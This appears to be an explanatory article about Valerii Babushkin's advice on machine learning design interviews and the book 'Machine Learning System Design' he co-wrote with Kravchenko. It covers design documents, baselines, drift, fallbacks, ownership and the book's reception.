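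His host had learned the value of this when he interviewed for a tech lead position and had to design a system to recommend places of interest. He proposed a metric and several simple rules, which left him little time for machine learning. The interviewer nodded throughout, so he thought it had gone well, but this interview was the reason he didn't get the job. Babushkin was surprised and suggested that the interviewer might have had a bad day, since every interview involves some luck. AlgoMaster warns of the opposite mistake, spending 20 minutes on model architectures and never explaining how the system would deliver its predictions. A quick sketch of the whole system protects against both mistakes.

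He thought candidates should be able to justify their choice of model, loss function and metrics, but saw little point in discussing how a neural network works internally unless the job was in research. Not every interviewer agrees, and he had himself had to work through the mathematics of training a particular kind of network layer. An interviewer at Facebook asked him to explain a metric he had named, which fits his view.

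Babushkin did not prepare for his own machine learning design interview. He relied on his experience, which he attributed to being in the right place at the right time. For people who haven't had the same opportunities, he mentioned practice interviews with Facebook employees, at about $200 each, and reading the kind of checklist that engineers use to review real systems. Facebook's checklist was 16 pages long.

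## The book on machine learning system design

*Machine Learning System Design* (2025), which Babushkin wrote with Kravchenko, is a 376-page guide to planning a machine learning system and keeping it working. It contains his fullest case for planning a system before building it. The book follows the order of a design document, a written plan that a team shares for comment before work starts and updates as the system changes. Manning dates the book January 2025, while shops list 25 February.

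### Two authors with different careers

Kravchenko started out in online marketing and Babushkin in chemometrics, which applies statistics to chemical measurements. Babushkin later worked for large companies and Kravchenko mostly for startups. They write in the preface that competing on Kaggle was the only part of their careers they had shared. Kravchenko is a Kaggle Master, one title below Babushkin's.

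Babushkin and Kravchenko had both seen good engineers build parts of a system that nobody could combine into a working whole. They described this problem on *Principles of ML system design*, an early sign-up page for news of the book. In a 2023 DataTalks.Club interview, *Build Scalable, Reliable ML Systems (MLOps)*, Kravchenko said he knew engineers who wrote better code than he did, and faster, but who failed when put in charge of a big system.

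The sign-up page used the book's original title, which the publisher wanted to change. Manning was already selling the unfinished book in May 2023, when KDnuggets' *Design effective & reliable machine learning systems!* offered a discount code for it. Goodreads' page for *Machine Learning System Design* still lists a 325-page edition from June 2024, so publication probably slipped by more than half a year. The authors also had to scale back their plans. Kravchenko said covering everything would have doubled the length the publisher expected and quadrupled the time.

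Kravchenko wrote most of the chapter on training pipelines, the programs that turn data into a trained model. Neither interview makes clear who wrote most of the other chapters. Of the book's two running examples, Babushkin took Supermegaretail, an invented retail chain, because he had worked in retail, and Kravchenko took PhotoStock Inc., an invented company that needs a search engine for its photos. Kravchenko and Babushkin (2025) thank Bogdan Pechenkin in the acknowledgements to *Machine Learning System Design* for helping to prepare draft chapters.

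### Sixteen chapters in the order of a plan

In the introduction to *Machine Learning System Design*, published by Manning, the authors warn that the book is "not beginner friendly". They expect readers to be able to follow an undergraduate machine learning textbook and to have solved real programming problems outside a course. They don't teach any particular technology.

| Part | Chapters | What the team works out |
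|---|---|---|
| 1. Preparations | Essentials of machine learning system design; Is there a problem?; Preliminary research; Design document | What the problem is, what a mistake would cost, and whether to build or buy |
| 2. Early stage | Loss functions and metrics; Gathering datasets; Validation schemas; Baseline solution | How to measure success, which data to use, and what the simplest solution is |
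| 3. Intermediate steps | Error analysis; Training pipelines; Features and feature engineering; Measuring and reporting results | Where the model fails and how to improve and test it |
| 4. Integration and growth | Integration; Monitoring and reliability; Serving and inference optimization; Ownership and maintenance | How the system goes live and who looks after it |

Babushkin said that each chapter describes a chapter of a real design document, so people who don't want to buy the book can use its table of contents as a template. This description doesn't quite fit the opening chapters, which are mostly introduction. From chapter 4 on, the authors develop design documents for the two invented companies piece by piece. In 2023 Kravchenko described Supermegaretail's project as a system for setting prices.

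The chapter *Design document* lists four myths, including the belief that every design document needs a template. Kravchenko would open a blank page and spend half the document on the problem, because inexperienced people tend to start with the solution. He had worked on a phone app that showed how sneakers would look on the user's feet. If people use such an app to choose shoes, the picture has to be realistic, but if they use it to make funny videos, it only has to look good. The team needs to know how people will use the app before it can choose a metric.

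He also recommends writing down "non-goals", the things a team has decided not to pursue. A model that is fast, accurate and finished in two weeks is unrealistic, so the document should record what the team is willing to give up.

### Why a project should fail on paper

Babushkin told DataTalks.Club in 2023 that the goal of a design document is for the project to fail, meaning that a bad project should fail after two or three weeks, before the company has spent six or nine months on it. Similarly, if a client asks for a building 10 kilometres tall, it is much better for the architect to find out from the drawings that it is impossible than after building the first 500 metres.

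If, to use invented figures, the document takes 3 weeks to write and a doomed project wastes 30, writing one for every project saves time overall when it stops more than one project in ten. Each stopped project saves 30 weeks, which is the time needed to write ten documents. If half of all projects are doomed, the document has to expose more than one in five of those.

A shorter document can be worth writing even if it leads to stopping far fewer projects. Kravchenko gave the example of a one- or two-page document, written in four hours, for a very simple system. Four hours is a tenth of a 40-hour week, so the document would be worth the time if it led to stopping more than one project in 300. But it would also reveal fewer problems.

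The calculation leaves out good projects that a company abandons by mistake. If the three-week document leads the company to drop one good project in twenty, and each would have brought a net benefit worth 40 weeks of work, the average loss per project rises from 3 weeks to 5. The document is then worthwhile only if it stops more than one doomed project for every six started. But documents can also help the projects that go ahead. A team that decides early whether its system must answer at once or can process data in batches may avoid rebuilding it later.

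Babushkin asked his host how many projects out of ten start without a proper design document. The host answered "nine and a half," Babushkin said it might be eight, and the host added that it depends on what "proper" means. These figures are anecdotal, and even an accurate one would not show that projects without design documents fail more often, which the argument depends on.

Writing a plan can reveal gaps in a team's knowledge, but some problems appear only when the team tries things out. Kravchenko's team released an early version of the sneaker app and found that some people filmed themselves near a mirror. The app detected four legs instead of two, and the shoe jumped between the real foot and its reflection. Kravchenko said the team "did not expect this at all".

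Both authors therefore recommend building a baseline, the simplest workable solution. A supermarket that wants to forecast bread sales could start by predicting the average, say 230 loaves, every day. If that forecast is wrong by 50 loaves on a typical day and a complex model is still wrong by 48, the company has learned with little work that the complex model may not be worth its cost. Babushkin estimated that skipping the baseline might delay a team by three months. In the chapter *Baseline solution*, the authors write that a mediocre model in use is usually better than "a great model on paper".

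Yan's more modest case, in *How to Write Design Docs for Machine Learning Systems*, is that design documents help their authors think deeply about the problem and get feedback. Babushkin gave the same reasons and said the best feedback a team can get is that it doesn't need machine learning. These benefits are easier to believe than a particular number of months saved, because they don't depend on how many projects are bound to fail.

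### Keeping the document up to date

The main objection to design documents is that they soon become wrong. Babushkin agreed, and said a document can be out of date the day after a team writes it. Someone makes a small change and doesn't bother to record it, and six months later the document describes a different system. He acknowledged that his comparison with construction doesn't hold on this point, because a building's plans rarely change once work has started.

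Babushkin recommended giving each chapter of the document a named owner to keep it current. The person responsible for the data, for example, would write the chapter on data and update it when something changed. Without a written list, ten people on a team may have ten different ideas of who is responsible for what. Babushkin thought this was worse than nobody knowing, because each person wrongly assumes that someone else is doing the work. He had never seen a company employ someone full-time just to maintain such a document.

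A program could also check the dates and warn the owner if, for example, engineers changed the code for one part of the system a week ago but last updated its chapter a year ago.

Babushkin would also count updates to the document in performance reviews, as some companies already count changes to code. He repeated his warning about metrics that become goals, since an engineer who needs ten updates by December can meet the target by correcting ten commas. He still wanted some incentive, because otherwise people would have little reason to do the work. He also recommended having colleagues review the changes, as they do with code, which would be safer than counting them.

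His original argument holds despite the objection. If a document leads a team to drop a bad project in its third week, it was worth writing, even if nobody opens it again. Updating it for years is separate work, which lets new colleagues read how the system works instead of interrupting the people who built it. He had seen this approach succeed at Yandex. For a small system that rarely changes, a few notes in the code may be enough.

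### The bus factor

A list of owners also shows a project's bus factor, or how many people it can lose before it stalls. Babushkin gave the example of a team of three people working on a system with three areas. The bus factor is three if everyone knows every area, but only one if each person knows a single area, because any departure then leaves an area that nobody understands.

An arrangement between his two extremes shows what the extra safety costs:

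| Areas each person knows | Areas learned in total | Bus factor |
|---|---|---|
| One | 3 | 1 |
| Two, so that two people know each area | 6 | 2 |
| All three | 9 | 3 |

Babushkin joked about founding a startup that would write design documents in which every employee was the only one who knew some area, so that the company could never lay anyone off. His own rule of giving each chapter a single owner can lead to the same situation. He said that areas should overlap, so each chapter needs an owner and at least one other person who understands it.

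Too much overlap means people spend time learning areas they may never work on. The chapter *Ownership and maintenance* discusses the dangers of both too much efficiency and too much redundancy. Babushkin's rule of thumb is to have more redundancy in the critical parts of a system.

### When the model goes wrong

A machine learning system can get worse even if nobody changes it. As the authors explain in *Monitoring and reliability*, a model learns from a limited amount of data and then has to work with data that may look different. Babushkin mentioned three kinds of change, or drift, which the bread forecast can illustrate:

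- **Data drift:** the information going into the model changes. The supermarket raises its bread prices above any the model has seen.
- **Concept drift:** the same information now leads to a different result. A bakery opens next door, and the supermarket sells less bread at the same price and in the same weather.
- **Prediction drift:** the model's answers change. Its average forecast rises from 230 loaves to 400.

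A team can check for data drift and prediction drift immediately because it has the inputs and the forecasts. To confirm concept drift, it has to compare the forecasts with what happened, which takes a day for bread but could take a month for the fraud detector Babushkin designed in his earlier interview. A change in the forecasts doesn't prove that anything is wrong. An average forecast of 400 loaves could be correct during a festival, or it could mean that a supplier has started sending prices in a different currency.

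Once the team knows that something has broken, it needs a fallback, a simpler substitute for the main model. Babushkin described a chain of them, each needing less data than the one before. In the supermarket, with invented forecasts for a Saturday, it might look like this:

| What still works | What makes the forecast | Loaves |
|---|---|---|
| All the data | The full model | 312 |
| Weekday, price and last week's sales | A smaller model using these three features | 290 |
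| Only the date | A hand-written rule: 200 on weekdays, 300 at weekends | 300 |
| Nothing | A constant | 230 |

The rule and the constant are crude, but the shop will still have bread on Saturday. They may also take little work to build, because a team that started with a baseline already has something similar. Fallbacks need regular testing, though, since nobody will notice a fault in a program that has not run for a year. A constant can also do harm in some systems, such as the fraud detector, where it could mean approving or blocking every payment.

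Babushkin puts fallbacks in the last part of the design document, when a working system already exists. This seems late for some of the decisions. The smaller model helps only if its three features come from a different source than the data that failed, and changing the sources at the end could take a lot of work. The authors give better advice in the chapter *Integration*, which also covers fallbacks. They say integration should start at the beginning of the project, not be left for a few weeks at the end.

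### What the book leaves out

Babushkin said in 2023 that he and Kravchenko had hoped to include an appendix on whether machine learning systems treat different groups of people fairly. It would have been as long as the book itself, so they saved the topic for a possible second book.

The printed book has no chapter on fairness. The closest match in its table of contents is "Fairness of residuals", a subsection of the chapter *Error analysis*. A residual is the difference between a prediction and the actual result, so the subsection appears to describe a check on how a model's errors are distributed. That would cover only part of fairness. A bank, for example, also has to decide which information about an applicant to use and how a rejected applicant can appeal.

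The omission matters more because the authors present the book as a checklist, so a reader may assume that anything missing is optional. Babushkin did say that teams could add their own chapter on fairness. *Machine Learning in Production* (MIT Press, 2025), a textbook based on a Carnegie Mellon course, covers fairness along with safety, security and explainability.

### Reception

Much of the published praise comes from people connected with the publisher. Manning chose the four enthusiastic quotations on its page for *Machine Learning System Design* to help sell the book. On Goodreads, Tony Holdroyd called it "excellent" on 25 February 2025, but also described the authors as "my colleagues from Manning Publishers".

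The harshest criticism came from one of more than ten early reviewers, who, by Kravchenko's account, gave up after three chapters and called the text boring and useless. Kravchenko said most of the others were happy. Some early readers found the two invented companies irrelevant, while others thought they were the only useful part.

The main Goodreads entry has 27 ratings, averaging about 4.3 out of 5. A separate entry for the Kindle edition has ten ratings, averaging 4.4, but Holdroyd's review appears on both, so the two groups overlap. Six of the eight written reviews on the main entry date from the first three weeks after the February release. All of those six except Holdroyd's come from accounts with four reviews or fewer, and one of those reviewers was still reading the book.

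The reviews from 2026 are more informative. A reader called TK liked following two different projects and expected the book to remain relevant in five years because it deals with problems instead of tools. TK also noted that the book contains no code, although Manning advertises "Examples in Python". Jaafar recommended it to engineers who know the basics, but found some sections too general and wanted more detailed case studies. Kirill Protasenia, who works outside machine learning, struggled with some terminology and thought some chapters lacked technical examples, but considered the book a decent checklist for engineers and their managers.

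These readers broadly agree with the authors about who the book suits, but they offer much less evidence that its method works. One reviewer wrote that the book had made their own system more reliable but gave no figures, and none of the reviewers described a design document that had stopped a bad project.
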